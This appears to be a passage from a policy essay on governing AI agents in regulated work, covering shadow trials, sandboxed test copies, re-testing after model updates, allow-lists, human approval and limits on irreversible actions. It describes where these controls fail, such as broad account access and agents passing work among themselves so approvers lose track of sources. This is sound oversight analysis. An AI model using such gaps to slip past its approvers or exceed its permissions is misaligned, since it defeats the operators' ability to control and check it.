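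Agents are harder to test in a shadow trial than models that give a single answer. An agent investigating the warm filling room might ask for a laboratory test of the vials, but nobody runs that test in a shadow trial, so the agent never gets the result it needs for its next step. The company could build a copy of its systems that gives realistic replies to the agent's requests. The FDA's proposed tests for agents would also need something like this. AISI and Anthropic found that such a copy needs real barriers of its own.

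The authority should apply only to one version of the agent with one set of tools. When the vendor changes the model, the agent should return to an earlier stage until it passes the tests again. A more capable model may be more dangerous, because its predecessor may have stayed within its limits only because it couldn't exceed them. If the vendor releases a new version every four months and the tests take six months, the agent will never get past the early stages unless the company can keep using one version or test faster.

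### Where the scheme holds and where it fails

An allow-list holds when an agent's permissions are as narrow as its task. For example, the agent that lists unsigned maintenance cards can read the cards but not change them. It follows a set procedure, and a fixed program counts the cards. If the engineer relies on the list, the airline also has to measure how often the agent misses an unsigned card and classify the list as part of the release decision.

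Task-based limits fail for a general office assistant whose listed task is "drafting letters" but whose account has access to the mailbox, the customer database and the payment system. Nobody can say in advance which decisions its work will affect, so the workflow can't be classified. Having a person approve its actions helps only if there are few requests and that person has the information to judge them. If several such assistants pass work to one another, even the person who approves the last step may not know where the figures came from.

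The scheme can allow a fairly unreliable agent to take actions that the company can reverse, provided that someone notices the errors in time and the company has capped how many actions the agent can take before then. Permanently barring the agent from such actions would be hard to defend if shadow trials showed that it made fewer serious errors than the staff. For actions that nobody can reverse, the company needs either strong evidence that the version of the agent it uses is reliable or a check that catches errors before they take effect. If it has neither, the task should stay with people or with fixed, tested software.
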